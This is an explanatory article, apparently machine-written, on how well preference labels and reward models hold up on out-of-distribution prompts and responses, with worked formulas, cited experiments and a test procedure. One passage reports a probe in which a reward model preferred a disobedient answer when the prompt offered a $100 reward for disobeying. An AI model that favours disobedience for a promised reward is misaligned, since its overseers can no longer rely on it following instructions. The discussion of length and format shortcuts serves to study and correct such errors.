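# How reliable preference labels and reward models are on out-of-distribution prompts

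## Preference labels, reward models and unfamiliar prompts

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Developers use these labels to turn a language model that only continues text into an assistant that follows some instructions and declines others. The labels may come from people, small models or a reward model, which is a network trained on earlier labels to give any prompt and response a numerical score. Any label or score used to train a model is a preference signal, and the language model that learns from it is the policy.

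The training signal from preference labels and reward models always comes from a limited set of prompts. Users then send the policy other prompts, which may be in another language, on a specialist subject, or of a kind that the labelers' instructions didn't cover. A prompt is out-of-distribution if prompts of its kind were rare or absent in the data that the labeler or reward model learned from. Errors on these prompts are hard to detect from the labels or scores alone, because a reward model returns a score for any text, and labelers who are required to choose between responses will pick one even when they are unsure.

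### One comparison, from label to policy

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool carpet, and a language model writes two answers. Answer A lists the steps in order, answer B only recommends a professional cleaner, and a labeler picks A. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses choices like this to train a reward model. Later papers commonly cite the account of RLHF in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). For that paper, about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt. The reward model's training set held 33,000 prompts. Ranking more responses adds comparisons but no new prompts, so the number of comparisons can make a dataset look broader than it is.

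To get from choices to scores, most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that ties the probability of a choice to the difference between two scores. For a prompt x and responses A and B with scores r(x, A) and r(x, B):

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability is σ(2 − 1), about 0.73. A difference of 3 gives about 0.95.

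Training adjusts the reward model so that the labels it has seen become probable. For each comparison the loss is

loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

and training lowers its average over the dataset. With the scores above, the loss is about 0.31 if the labeler picked A and about 1.31 if the labeler picked B. The second case also pushes the scores harder, by a factor of about 2.7, since the prediction was further from the label. If labelers compared this pair a hundred times and chose A in 73 of them, a difference of about 1 would fit their choices best.

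The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to the carpet question would not change any prediction. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) shows that two reward functions imply the same preferences if they differ only by a term that depends only on the prompt. Comparing answers to the same prompt therefore does not put scores for different prompts on a common scale, and a high raw score on an unfamiliar question is not by itself evidence of a good answer.

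Preference labels are noisy. Ouyang and colleagues report that their training labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Reward models trained on four of five groups of labelers predicted the choices of those same labelers with 72.4% accuracy and those of the fifth group with 69.6%. Accuracy here is pairwise, meaning the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the response the labeler preferred. In this literature, accuracy well below 95% is normal for a working reward model.

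In the last stage the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts for this, none with human labels, so the reward model was the only judge. They also subtracted a penalty, so that the policy in effect maximizes

r(x, y) − β · log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

where π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives response y, π_ref is the model from which training started, and β sets the strength of the penalty. One purpose, as Rafailov and colleagues explain, is to keep the policy close to the distribution on which the reward model is accurate. But the penalty compares two models on the same prompt. It limits how odd the responses can become, and it does nothing about an odd prompt.

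Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. The policy that maximizes the penalized objective above is π_ref reweighted by exp(r/β). Rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy: r(x, y) equals β · log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. DPO puts the remaining term, called the implicit reward, into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the policy directly on the labels. Suppose β = 0.1 and training has made the preferred response about 148 times (e⁵) more probable than it was under π_ref and the rejected one 148 times less probable. The implicit rewards then differ by 0.1 × (5 + 5) = 1, which again gives a preference probability of 0.73. In its basic form, DPO never scores fresh responses to unlabeled prompts, so its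 performance on unfamiliar prompts depends entirely on how the policy generalizes. Rafailov and colleagues left open how this generalization compares with that of a policy trained with an explicit reward model.

### Weak labelers and strong students

Expert labels are expensive, and for some tasks no person can judge the responses well. In these cases, developers use a weak labeler, which is a person or model that supplies preference labels but judges less well than the model in training could. The strong student is the more capable model that learns from those labels. Gold labels are the labels that an experiment treats as correct, usually the human labels that came with the dataset. People often disagree about labels, so gold labels are correct only by convention.

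In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) set up the experiment that most work on weak labelers now copies. For preference data, they split the comparisons in half. They trained a small model on the gold labels for the first half and used it to label the second half. They then trained a large model, the strong student, on those labels alone. A second copy of the large model, trained on gold labels, served as the performance ceiling. Because the small model's labels were probabilities, such as 0.73 for A, rather than single choices, the student can learn how confident the small model was as well as which response it preferred. This helps only if the small model's confidence matches how often it is right.

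Their summary measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak labeler) / (ceiling − weak labeler)

where each term is an accuracy against gold labels on the same test set. Take an invented case in which the weak labeler reaches 70%, the student 73% and the ceiling 80%. The student has closed 3 of the 10 points, so PGR is 30%. A student no better than its labeler gets 0, and one that matches the ceiling gets 100%. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025), a theoretical treatment that writes the measure as a ratio of reductions in error, notes that it usually lies between those two values.

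Performance gap recovered (PGR) is often hard to interpret on preference data because its denominator, the accuracy gap between the weak labeler and the ceiling, can be tiny. With a gap of 10 points, one point of student accuracy moves PGR by 10 percentage points. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a weak-to-strong experiment on Anthropic Helpful, a set of human comparisons of assistant responses, using a small and a large Qwen model. The weak labeler reached 71.05% accuracy and the ceiling was 71.31%. That gap of 0.26 points amounts to about six of the 2,332 test pairs and is smaller than the variation between training runs with different random seeds. With a gap this small, one point of student accuracy moves PGR by roughly 385 percentage points. A student with 71.50% accuracy had a PGR of 173%, although it beat the labeler by less than half a point,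 and another with 67.63% accuracy had a PGR of about −1,300%. The plain difference in accuracy between student and labeler is a better measure when the gap is small, and the paper reports it alongside PGR for that reason.

### Three changes that share a name

Researchers wanted reward models to work outside their training data before chat assistants used them. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) wrote about agents that act in an environment, such as a video game, and learn from a reward model that a user trains. They wanted the reward model to be accurate on states the agent has never visited, so that it would steer the agent toward good courses of action it has not yet tried and away from bad ones before it tries them. For a language model, a state corresponds roughly to a prompt together with the response so far. Leike and colleagues considered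 unfamiliar states a more severe problem for the reward model than for the policy, since further training can sometimes repair a policy as long as the reward model is intact. They knew of no principled solution. Their fallbacks were to detect unfamiliar inputs and defer to a person, or to widen the training data until it covers every relevant case.

"Out of distribution" has since come to cover several different changes. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, provide a clean way to separate them. They write the probability of a labeled comparison as a product:

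P(prompt) × P(two responses | prompt) × P(label | prompt and two responses)

Each factor can change while the others stay the same. For example, a labeler might have learned from comparisons like the one about the carpet, where the question is an ordinary household one and the more helpful answer is better. A user might then ask how to open a neighbor's front door without a key.

In prompt shift, only the prompts change. The same language model still writes both answers, and the more helpful one still counts as better. If the new prompts ask about lock-picking, for example, the labeler has to tell good instructions from bad ones and may lack the knowledge to do it.

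Response shift occurs when the questions stay on the same topics but the answers change, for example because a newer model writes answers that are three times as long and have headings. It also happens without anyone switching models, because training changes what the policy writes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the reward model is the best available fit to responses from the starting policy, but as the policy moves away, a different reward model would fit its responses better. If the reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly, even unlimited comparisons from the starting policy may not lead to the best final policy.

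The third possibility is that the standard changes. Suppose the prompt is the lock question, answer A gives full instructions, and answer B declines and suggests calling the neighbor. Under the old instructions, A wins. If the developer now puts avoiding harm first, B wins, even though the prompt and responses are the same. Something similar happened within a single project when Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first in training but asked labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

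A rater's standard can also shift without anyone deciding to change it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers raters whose judgments vary with their state as they work. If these effects are independent across raters and over time, and the judgments center on a stable preference, the effects act like extra noise. If they persistently push judgments in one direction, they do not average out, and the reward model fits a mixture of standards.

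*Model-Based Domain Generalization* (2021) defines covariate shift as a change in the inputs and concept shift as a change in the correct label for a given input. In these general machine learning terms, prompt shift and response shift are both covariate shift, while a changed standard is concept shift. A labeler who cannot follow the new prompts ends up guessing, so accuracy drifts toward 50%. A labeler who faithfully applies the old standard can fall far below 50%, because on questions like the one about the lock, better judgment under the old standard contradicts the new label more often. More comparisons under the old instructions would help in the first case but entrench the error in the second.

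Experiments do not always test new prompts separately from other changes. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) shifted prompts and responses separately in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, but the more common test is to train a reward model on one public dataset and evaluate it on another. Le and colleagues did this and acknowledge that everything changes at once. Prompts in HelpSteer3, one of their helpfulness datasets, average 565 tokens (word fragments) against 162 in Anthropic Helpful, and preferred responses average 389 against 56. The labels also differ, since people made binary choices for Anthropic Helpful and gave graded preferences for HelpSteer3, while GPT-4 judged the responses in a third dataset, UltraFeedback. Researchers therefore cannot attribute a drop in accuracy from one of these datasets to another to the prompts alone.

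### Two points at which shift can enter

Distribution shift can affect the labels themselves. For example, a labeler who learned from household questions may have to label questions about locks, medicines and weapons. Any mistakes go into the training data, and the strong student learns from them as if they were correct. The student may then perform badly even on prompts for which it had labels.

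The problem can also arise after labeling. Suppose the labeler sees only household questions and labels them as well as anyone could expect, but the student or reward model trained on those labels is then applied to questions about harm. No label is wrong for its own prompt. The weakness is in what the model learned, perhaps a preference for complete step-by-step answers, which suited questions about carpets but is a poor guide for questions about locks.

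In the ordinary pipeline, a reward model learns from human comparisons on one set of prompts and must then transfer to others. It also acts as the labeler during policy training, so the policy learns the reward model's errors. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) bounds the damage with an amplification factor, which grows as the prompts and responses in policy training depart from those on which the reward model learned. To see why this shift matters, suppose a reward model is right on 75% of pairs from common prompts and 55% of pairs from a rare kind. If the rare kind makes up 1% of the test data, measured accuracy is 74.8%. If it makes up 20% of the prompts in use, the same model's accuracy there is 71%. Neither average shows that the model is barely better than chance on the rare prompts.

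An experimenter with gold labels can distinguish labeling errors from errors in transfer to unfamiliar prompts. Comparing the weak labels with gold labels on the same prompts measures the labeling errors. To test transfer, the experimenter trains a second copy of the student on gold labels for the familiar prompts and tests both copies on the unfamiliar ones. Any shortfall that both copies share cannot come from the weak labeler, and better labels on the familiar prompts would not remove it.

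## Testing a reward model on new prompts and new responses

Testing a reward model on a second public dataset changes the prompts, the responses and the labeling rules at the same time. A more informative test changes only one of them.

Testing a reward model under response shift is fairly easy. The experimenter keeps the prompts, has a different language model write the responses, and asks the same labelers to judge them under the same instructions. Prompt shift is harder to test because new prompts also need new responses. The experimenter can keep the model that writes the responses, its sampling settings, the labelers and their instructions, but every new pair still needs a gold label.

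A cheaper option, which needs no new labels, is to change existing pairs in ways that should not affect the label, for example by translating or paraphrasing the prompt. The reward model's results on each pair can then be compared before and after the change. But the subject stays the same: a question about wool carpets is still about wool carpets after translation. Such a test can show whether the reward model handles the new wording, but it gives little evidence of whether the model can judge responses on an unfamiliar subject.

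### The translation experiment of 2023

LeVine and colleagues tested a reward model based on DeBERTa, a language model that reads text but does not write it and is very small by current standards. The test data were English posts, each with two summaries and a human's choice between them. They machine-translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German, one language at a time, and averaged the results.

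| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the prompts lowered the reward model's accuracy by 2 points, and translating the responses lowered it by 6.6. Translating both lowered it by 7.9 points, slightly less than the sum of the two separate drops.

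The last column measures calibration, which is the agreement between confidence and the share of judgments that are correct. A reward model's confidence in a comparison is the Bradley-Terry probability of the response it scores higher, so it lies between 50% and 100%. To compute expected calibration error (ECE), the experimenter sorts the pairs into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of pairs:

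ECE = Σ (pairs in bin / all pairs) × |average confidence in bin − accuracy in bin|

For example, suppose 60 of 100 pairs fall in a bin with an average confidence of 95%, and the model gets 51 of them (85%) right. The other 40 have an average confidence of 65%, and the model gets 26 of them (65%) right. The ECE is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 percentage points. LeVine and colleagues used ten equal bins from 0 to 100%, but a pairwise judge can fill only the upper five.

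Oddly, calibration improved when the prompts were translated but got worse when the responses were. Average confidence helps to explain this. If the reward model was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence equals the accuracy in the table plus the ECE, which is about 87% on the original pairs, 81% with translated prompts and 86% with translated responses. Translating the prompts therefore lowered confidence by almost 6 points and accuracy by only 2, which brought the two closer together. Translating the responses lowered accuracy by nearly 7 points and confidence by about 1. The gaps between scores stayed almost as wide as before, but the model gave the higher score to the wrong response more often.

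LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted and replaced words at random, with increasing probability. In responses, light scrambling lowered accuracy faster than confidence. Heavy scrambling lowered confidence too, and calibration ended up better than on clean text. That improvement isn't very reassuring, since a model with 50% confidence that is right half the time has an ECE of zero. Translation had about the same effect as a 15% chance of changing each word. Confidence is therefore least trustworthy on mildly unusual responses, which a partly trained policy or a newer model is likely to write.

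The experiment covers only one small model, one task and three European languages. The 0.08-point spread that the paper reports for the translated-prompt result is the variation between languages. It doesn't include variation from the choice of test pairs, because all three translations used the same pairs. A German post with two English summaries is also artificial. Few people who submit a German post want an English summary, and no labeler compared the summaries as responses to the German post, because the label comes from the English original.

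A reader can often pick the better of two summaries without seeing the original post, since one may be garbled or obviously too short. LeVine and colleagues found that even completely random prompts lowered accuracy less than they expected, and concluded that reward models are relatively insensitive to unfamiliar prompts. But the drop would also be small if the model had made little use of the prompt even when it was familiar. In that case, the small drop results from the choice of task and is not evidence of robustness.

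### Explicit reward models and implicit rewards

The implicit reward of a model trained with DPO can also rank responses, and some developers use it to label new data. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared it with an explicit reward model, which is trained separately to output a score. They used five settings with distribution shifts. In three, they trained on one preference dataset and tested on five others, so everything changed at once. The fourth was a response shift in which two versions of Llama 3 wrote new answers to UltraFeedback prompts and GPT-4 labeled them. The fifth was a prompt shift from summaries of Reddit posts to summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, with the same group of labelers. This is a more natural prompt shift than translation because the subject matter changes.

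Across the five settings, the implicit reward was less accurate than the explicit model by 3% on average and by 7% at most. The explicit model was more accurate in more than 90% of experiments on shifted data but in only 52% on familiar data, where there was no consistent difference.

The choice between the two types matters less than the distribution shift. The explicit model's accuracy fell from 76.6% on familiar data to 66.3% on the other datasets, and the implicit reward's fell from 76.7% to 63.5%. These figures are averages over the nine combinations of model and training set in the three mixed settings. However, when Lin and colleagues trained the smallest model, Gemma-2B, on Chatbot Arena conversations, the implicit reward did about a point better than the explicit model on two of the five unfamiliar datasets.

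They also checked whether the difference affects the final policy. Starting from a DPO-trained Gemma-2B, they ran two more rounds of training, using either the explicit reward model or the implicit reward to label the model's own responses to a new set of prompts. The policy's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit model's labels and to 11.1% with the implicit reward's labels.

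*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up that shares an author with this study, complicates the result. The team trained both types on UltraFeedback using six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They then had GPT-4.1 paraphrase or translate the responses while the prompts stayed in English, so only the responses shifted. To test a change of domain, they used math and code problems, some from RewardBench, a widely used collection of test pairs for reward models.

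| Test set | What changed | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Nothing | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | Responses | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| UltraFeedback, French | Responses | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish | Responses | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| RewardBench math | Prompts and responses | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| RewardMATH | Prompts and responses | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| RewardBench code | Prompts and responses | 75.4% | 83.0% |

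The explicit model was better whenever the subject stayed the same and only the wording changed. Razin and colleagues attribute this to the implicit reward depending more on exact wording. In a small controlled test with hand-written statements of agreement and disagreement, the implicit reward ranked the original statements perfectly but got about 98% of the paraphrased ones wrong, while the explicit model made no errors on either. On math and code, however, the implicit reward was better on average, at 72.0% against 62.1%.

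The math and code results need some caution, partly because each test set holds only 200 pairs. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) also point out in *reWordBench* that every correct solution in RewardBench's math pairs puts its final answer in a LaTeX box, while every incorrect one puts it under an "Answer" heading. When they swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from above 95% to as low as 73%. Some of the 22-point difference on RewardBench math may therefore reflect which format each type of reward scores higher. The two types tied on RewardMATH, the other math set.

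The two papers also report different results on familiar data, where Lin and colleagues found a tie and Razin and colleagues found a gap of more than 10 points. The two groups trained their models differently. Lin and colleagues chose the number of passes over the data by accuracy on held-out pairs, and ended up with one or two. Razin and colleagues used five passes, by which point both types of model fit more than 99% of the training pairs. An explicit model is probably the better default when the wording of responses will change. For a new domain, it makes sense to test both.

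### Separating shift from difficulty

A reward model can score lower on new data because it transfers badly, or because the new pairs are harder to judge or have noisier labels. In Lin and colleagues' experiments with Gemma-2B, an explicit reward model trained on UltraFeedback scored 77.7% on UltraFeedback and 58.0% on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of human comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. A model trained on HH-RLHF itself scored only 70.4% there, so the shift accounts for about 12 points of the 20-point drop.

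On Chatbot Arena, the UltraFeedback model scored 74.4%, about 3 points below its score on familiar data. A model trained on Arena scored 74.1%, so the shift caused no measurable loss of accuracy, although Arena's smaller training set (22,000 comparisons against 340,000) probably lowers the achievable score somewhat. Comparing against a model trained on the target data can also reveal a larger loss. In experiments by Razin and colleagues, the explicit reward model trained on UltraFeedback scored 59.4% on RewardMATH. That is about 16 points below its 75.2% on familiar data, but 38 points below the 97.1% that the same language models reached when trained on RewardMATH.

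In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA-30B as a reward model on one kind of instruction and tested it on another. They did this for 69 pairs in eight categories of shift, including skill, difficulty, language and context. They also tuned the same base model on up to 650 examples of each target and called the resulting accuracy its "target-tuned capability". Dividing the original reward model's accuracy on the target by this figure gives the share of the model's ability that the original training brought out. For example, a reward model trained only on Python programming judged answers about US history with 84% accuracy, which was 87% of the target-tuned capability.

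That evidence suggests that prompt shift reduces accuracy only slightly, even when the new prompts have almost nothing in common with the old ones. But Clymer and colleagues also wrote targets to probe for particular mistakes, and the same model did much worse on those. It often preferred a disobedient answer if the prompt mentioned a $100 reward for disobeying. When a prompt explicitly asked for an inaccurate answer, it preferred an accurate one. It also preferred answers that repeated common human misconceptions. Larger models transferred better across broad changes of subject but, on average, did no better on the probes.

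Clymer and colleagues compared the reward model with a rule that always picks the response that is more predictable according to a language model. The reward model agreed with this rule on 70% of the test pairs and with the correct labels on 66%. This helps explain the contrast, because the more predictable answer to an ordinary question is usually also the better one. A model that follows something like this rule will therefore appear to understand new subjects, but it will fail when the prompt makes the less predictable answer correct.

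Clymer and colleagues trained models on easy items and tested them on hard ones in several areas. Their list of 15 shifts that models handled poorly includes the easy-to-hard shifts for general instructions and programming, but not those for math and science exams. They also chose the list for variety, so this is weak evidence that transfer to harder prompts depends on the subject.

### When the prompt decides which response is better

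*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) tests whether reward models use the prompt when they rank solutions to math problems. A language model writes several solutions to each problem, the reward model picks one, and the experimenters check whether it is correct. Deleting the problem statement before scoring made only a minor difference to accuracy. Pairing the solutions with the statement of a different problem lowered accuracy more than any other change tested. So the reward models did use the problem statement, mainly to check that it matched the solution, but could mostly do without it when it was missing.

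*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) is a benchmark designed so that this shortcut cannot work. Each of its 1,097 items has four responses to the same basic request, which differ in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. It also has four prompts, each written so that a different response fits best. In one item about armed robbery, a terse, highly formal response best fits a request for a precise legal definition, and a long, casual one best fits a request for an explanation to teenagers at a safety workshop.

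A scorer that ignored the prompt would rank the four responses the same way every time. For any two responses, one prompt favors the first and another favors the second, so the baseline for pairwise accuracy is 50%. The scorer's top choice would be correct for one prompt in four, which makes the baseline for picking the best response 25%.

Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models. The best pairwise accuracy was 69.97%, from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, and the best score for picking the top response was 49.27%, from a much larger general-purpose model prompted to rank all four responses. Current reward models take the prompt into account, but even the best pairwise score is only about 40% of the way from the baseline of ignoring the prompt to a perfect score. In the one direct comparison of reward types, the explicit Tulu 3 reward model scored 62.7% and its DPO counterpart scored 55.4%, barely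 above the baseline.

The benchmark also has three phrasings of every prompt, and Zhou and Li count how often a model ranks the four responses identically under all three. The Skywork model did so 58% of the time. This figure means little without the model's accuracy, because a model that ignored the prompt would rank the responses identically every time.

RMGAP has limits as a test of unfamiliar prompts. It measures how well a reward model uses the prompt, but it has no matched set of familiar prompts, so it cannot show how much accuracy falls when the prompts become unfamiliar. Language models wrote all the responses and the tailored prompts. Other models did most of the quality control, and people checked a random 20% of items. The way each item was built determines which response counts as correct. The responses differ mostly in style, so a reward model could score well on RMGAP and still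 misjudge answers to a question about drug doses.

### Does prompt shift still cost less?

Experiments on newer models confirm the half of the 2023 result that concerns new responses. When Razin and colleagues paraphrased or translated only the responses, the accuracy of explicit reward models fell by 6.5 to 10.7 points, in line with the 6.6-point drop that LeVine and colleagues found for the much older DeBERTa model.

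A change in prompts can also greatly reduce a reward model's accuracy. The loss seems to be small when the new prompts need the same kind of judgment as the old ones, or when the better response is recognizable without the prompt. It is larger when the prompt calls for a skill that the training data did not bring out. The explicit reward models trained on UltraFeedback were close to guessing on RewardBench math, even though the same language models can judge math well after training on math preferences. The loss is also larger when a detail of the prompt reverses the usual preference, as in the probes of Clymer and colleagues.

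These comparisons are confounded because a change of domain alters the responses along with the prompts. The labels in a math dataset also reflect only correctness, whereas UltraFeedback's labels reflect overall quality. None of the experiments above combines natural new prompts with new response sources in the four-way design that LeVine and colleagues used for translation. A developer who needs to know which shift does more harm in a particular application will have to measure it.

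Tests in other languages, for example, can understate the problem. Users who write in Polish generally want answers in Polish, so a realistic test translates both prompts and responses. M-RewardBench does this for 23 languages other than English. *mR3* (2025) cites earlier studies as showing that reward models still do worse in those languages than in English. *CroCo* (2026) finds that recent models, including the same Skywork model, beat the benchmark's original baselines and can tell good responses from poor ones across languages. This progress was measured on translated English test items, which leave out questions that only speakers of a particular language would ask.

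Small changes to the input can also reduce a reward model's accuracy as much as a new language does. Wu and colleagues applied 28 changes to RewardBench items that should not affect which response is better, such as typos, extra quotation marks and paraphrases. With these changes, the accuracy of a reward model they trained in the standard way fell from 93.6% to 78.3% on ordinary chat and from 86.6% to 65.9% on reasoning. Among seven leading reward models with a separate scoring output, the best one on the original items lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes, so a ranking on a standard benchmark is a poor guide to which reward model will do best on other inputs.

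### A test procedure

The first step is to hold out entire kinds of prompts. A random split puts near-duplicates on both sides, so the experimenter should remove a whole subject, language or difficulty level from the training data and keep it for testing. Four test sets then separate the two shifts:

| Test set | Prompts | Responses come from |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Familiar | The model that wrote the training responses |
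| Prompt shift | Held-out kind | The same model |
| Response shift | Familiar | A newer model, or the current policy |
| Both | Held-out kind | The newer model or current policy |

The same labelers should judge all four sets under the same instructions, without knowing which set a pair belongs to. Fine-tuning a second copy of the reward model on a few hundred more pairs of the held-out kind, kept separate from the test pairs, can give an estimate of the ceiling. If the full experiment is expensive, a pilot with a smaller model is worth running. Clymer and colleagues found that accuracy across their 69 shifts correlated at 0.90 between LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-30B, although the two models are from the same family and differ in size by only about a factor of four.

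The next question is how many pairs the test needs. Small drops are surprisingly hard to see. By the usual convention of a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real drop, two separate test sets each need about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

pairs, where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. A drop from 72% to 70% needs 7.85 × (0.2016 + 0.21) / 0.0004, or about 8,100 pairs in each set.

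When a test uses the same pairs before and after a change, such as paraphrase or translation, only the pairs where the model switches between right and wrong provide evidence about a difference in accuracy. If f is the share of pairs that switch in either direction, the test needs about 7.85 × f / (p₁ − p₂)² pairs.

| Drop from 72% | Separate sets, pairs in each | Same pairs, 20% switch |
|---|---|---|
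| 2 points | 8,100 | 3,900 |
| 5 points | 1,300 | 630 |
| 10 points | 340 | 160 |

If only 10% of pairs switch, about 2,000 pairs are enough to detect a 2-point drop. With 200 pairs per set, as in the tests by Razin and colleagues, a comparison between two separate sets would reliably detect only drops of about 13 points or more. Each subject or language the developer wants to report on separately needs the full number of pairs.

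These figures are for one pair per prompt. Four responses to a prompt give six pairs, but a reward model that misinterprets the prompt may get several of them wrong. If results for pairs from the same prompt correlate at 0.2, the required number of pairs doubles, because the multiplier is 1 + (6 − 1) × 0.2. The 8,100 pairs become 16,200, from 2,700 prompts. The experimenter can get accurate error bars in this case by resampling whole prompts instead of single pairs, as *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) does.

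Before blaming a drop on the prompts, the experimenter should also run some checks:

- **Use of the prompt.** Score the responses again with a blank or generic prompt, and with the prompt of another item. If accuracy barely changes with a blank prompt, the test cannot say much about prompt shift. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski rescore each response under a fixed generic instruction, wrong prompts and three paraphrases.
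- **Length.** Count how often the preferred response is the longer one. Le and colleagues found that this share differs between public harmlessness datasets, so a reward model that favors length can gain or lose accuracy from the change of dataset alone.
- **Format.** Look for any marker that appears only in the preferred or only in the rejected responses, like the boxed answers in RewardBench, and swap it.
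- **Closeness of the pair.** Similar responses are harder to rank. The standard model that Wu and colleagues trained scored 93.6% on ordinary chat and 70.6% on chat pairs with subtler differences, before they altered any inputs. Have labelers rate how much better the preferred response is, and compare pairs with similar ratings.
- **Validity of the label.** Have people check a sample of the transformed pairs. Razin and colleagues read 40 of their paraphrases and found one that had changed the meaning. On new prompts, measure how often the labelers agree with each other, since disagreement lowers the accuracy that any reward model can reach.

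Pairwise accuracy cannot show whether scores for different prompts are comparable. This matters when a developer uses scores to pick the best training examples from a pool that covers many prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained two versions of a reward model, and the only difference was that one was also trained to fit the average rating of each prompt's responses. The other version was slightly better at ranking responses to the same prompt, at 76.1% against 75.3%. But when each version picked the top 30% of a mixed pool, the responses picked by that other version had a lower average human rating, by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 4. A developer who plans to filter data this way should therefore have people rate a sample of what the reward model keeps from familiar and unfamiliar prompts.

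## Why reward models misjudge unfamiliar prompts

A reward model can fit its training labels without learning why people preferred one response to another. In the carpet example, the labeler picked the answer that explained the steps, which was also the longer one. The Bradley-Terry loss falls when the scores track any property that separates preferred from rejected responses in the training data. If longer answers win most of those comparisons, rewarding length lowers the loss, as does rewarding good advice. A property that predicts the labels without being the reason for them is called a shortcut. Shortcuts cause errors on new prompts where they favor a different response than the real reason would, for example when the user wants a one-word answer.

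One way to look for shortcuts is to collect a reward model's errors and see which properties correlate with them. This doesn't show which properties cause the errors, and the properties often occur together. For example, long answers also have more headings, and some language models write longer answers than others. The other way is to change one thing in the test pair, the training data or the reward model and check whether the judgment changes.

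### Measuring what a reward model memorizes

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, compared how reward models judge a pair they have trained on with how they judge the same pair when they have not. The difference is the pair's counterfactual memorization:

CM = average P(preferred response wins), pair in training data − average P(preferred response wins), pair held out

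P is the Bradley-Terry probability, and each average is taken over several reward models. Suppose a pair has averages of 0.90 and 0.40. Its CM is 0.50, so the reward models get it right only because they have seen its label. A pair with averages of 0.95 and 0.93 has a CM of 0.02, because the models can already judge it from what they learned from other pairs. A pair with averages of 0.30 and 0.28 also has a CM of 0.02, but in this case the models have learned neither the label nor a rule that predicts it. Because CM doesn't distinguish the last two cases, Verhoeven and colleagues also analyze the two averages separately.

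The researchers trained 25 reward models on different subsets of each dataset, so that every pair was in 20 subsets and missing from 5. They kept each user's conversations together so that a reward model couldn't learn a user's taste from one conversation and apply it to a held-out one.

| | PRISM | Community (English subset) |
|---|---|---|
| Users | About 1,400, in 38 countries | About 770, in India and the US |
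| Preference pairs | 57,900 | 137,000 |
| Source of responses | 21 language models in the first turn, then the winner | One language model |
| Label | A rating from 1 to 100 for each response | The best of four responses |

Verhoeven and colleagues trained small reward models built on Llama-3.2-1B, updating only a set of added weights equal to about 2% of the total. They made three passes over the data, although validation accuracy peaked after the first. By the third, it had fallen from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community. The extra passes make memorization easier to see, but the results therefore describe reward models trained for longer than a careful developer would choose.

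To find out which pairs the models memorized, the team annotated every response with 84 features, such as length, politeness and whether it refused the request, and added the datasets' information about users and models. They trained a small network to predict each pair's CM from these features, then used SHAP, a standard attribution method, to estimate how much each feature contributed to each prediction. The network explained 39% of the variation in CM on PRISM and about a third on Community. Some of the unexplained variation is probably noise, since each held-out average comes from only five reward models.

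### Easy pairs, familiar authors and long answers

Most pairs needed little memorization. In both datasets, a strong human preference was one of the best predictors that a pair would need more. When a PRISM user had rated one response far above the other, reward models trained on that pair separated the two responses confidently. For reward models that hadn't trained on the pair, the size of the rating gap made almost no difference to how confidently they separated the responses, except at the extremes.

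Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation because, ideally, a reward model would apply general rules to clear cases and memorize only close ones. They attribute it to the loss, which keeps falling as the score gap on an already correctly ranked pair widens. Widening the gap from 1 to 3 cuts the loss from 0.31 to 0.05 without changing any ranking.

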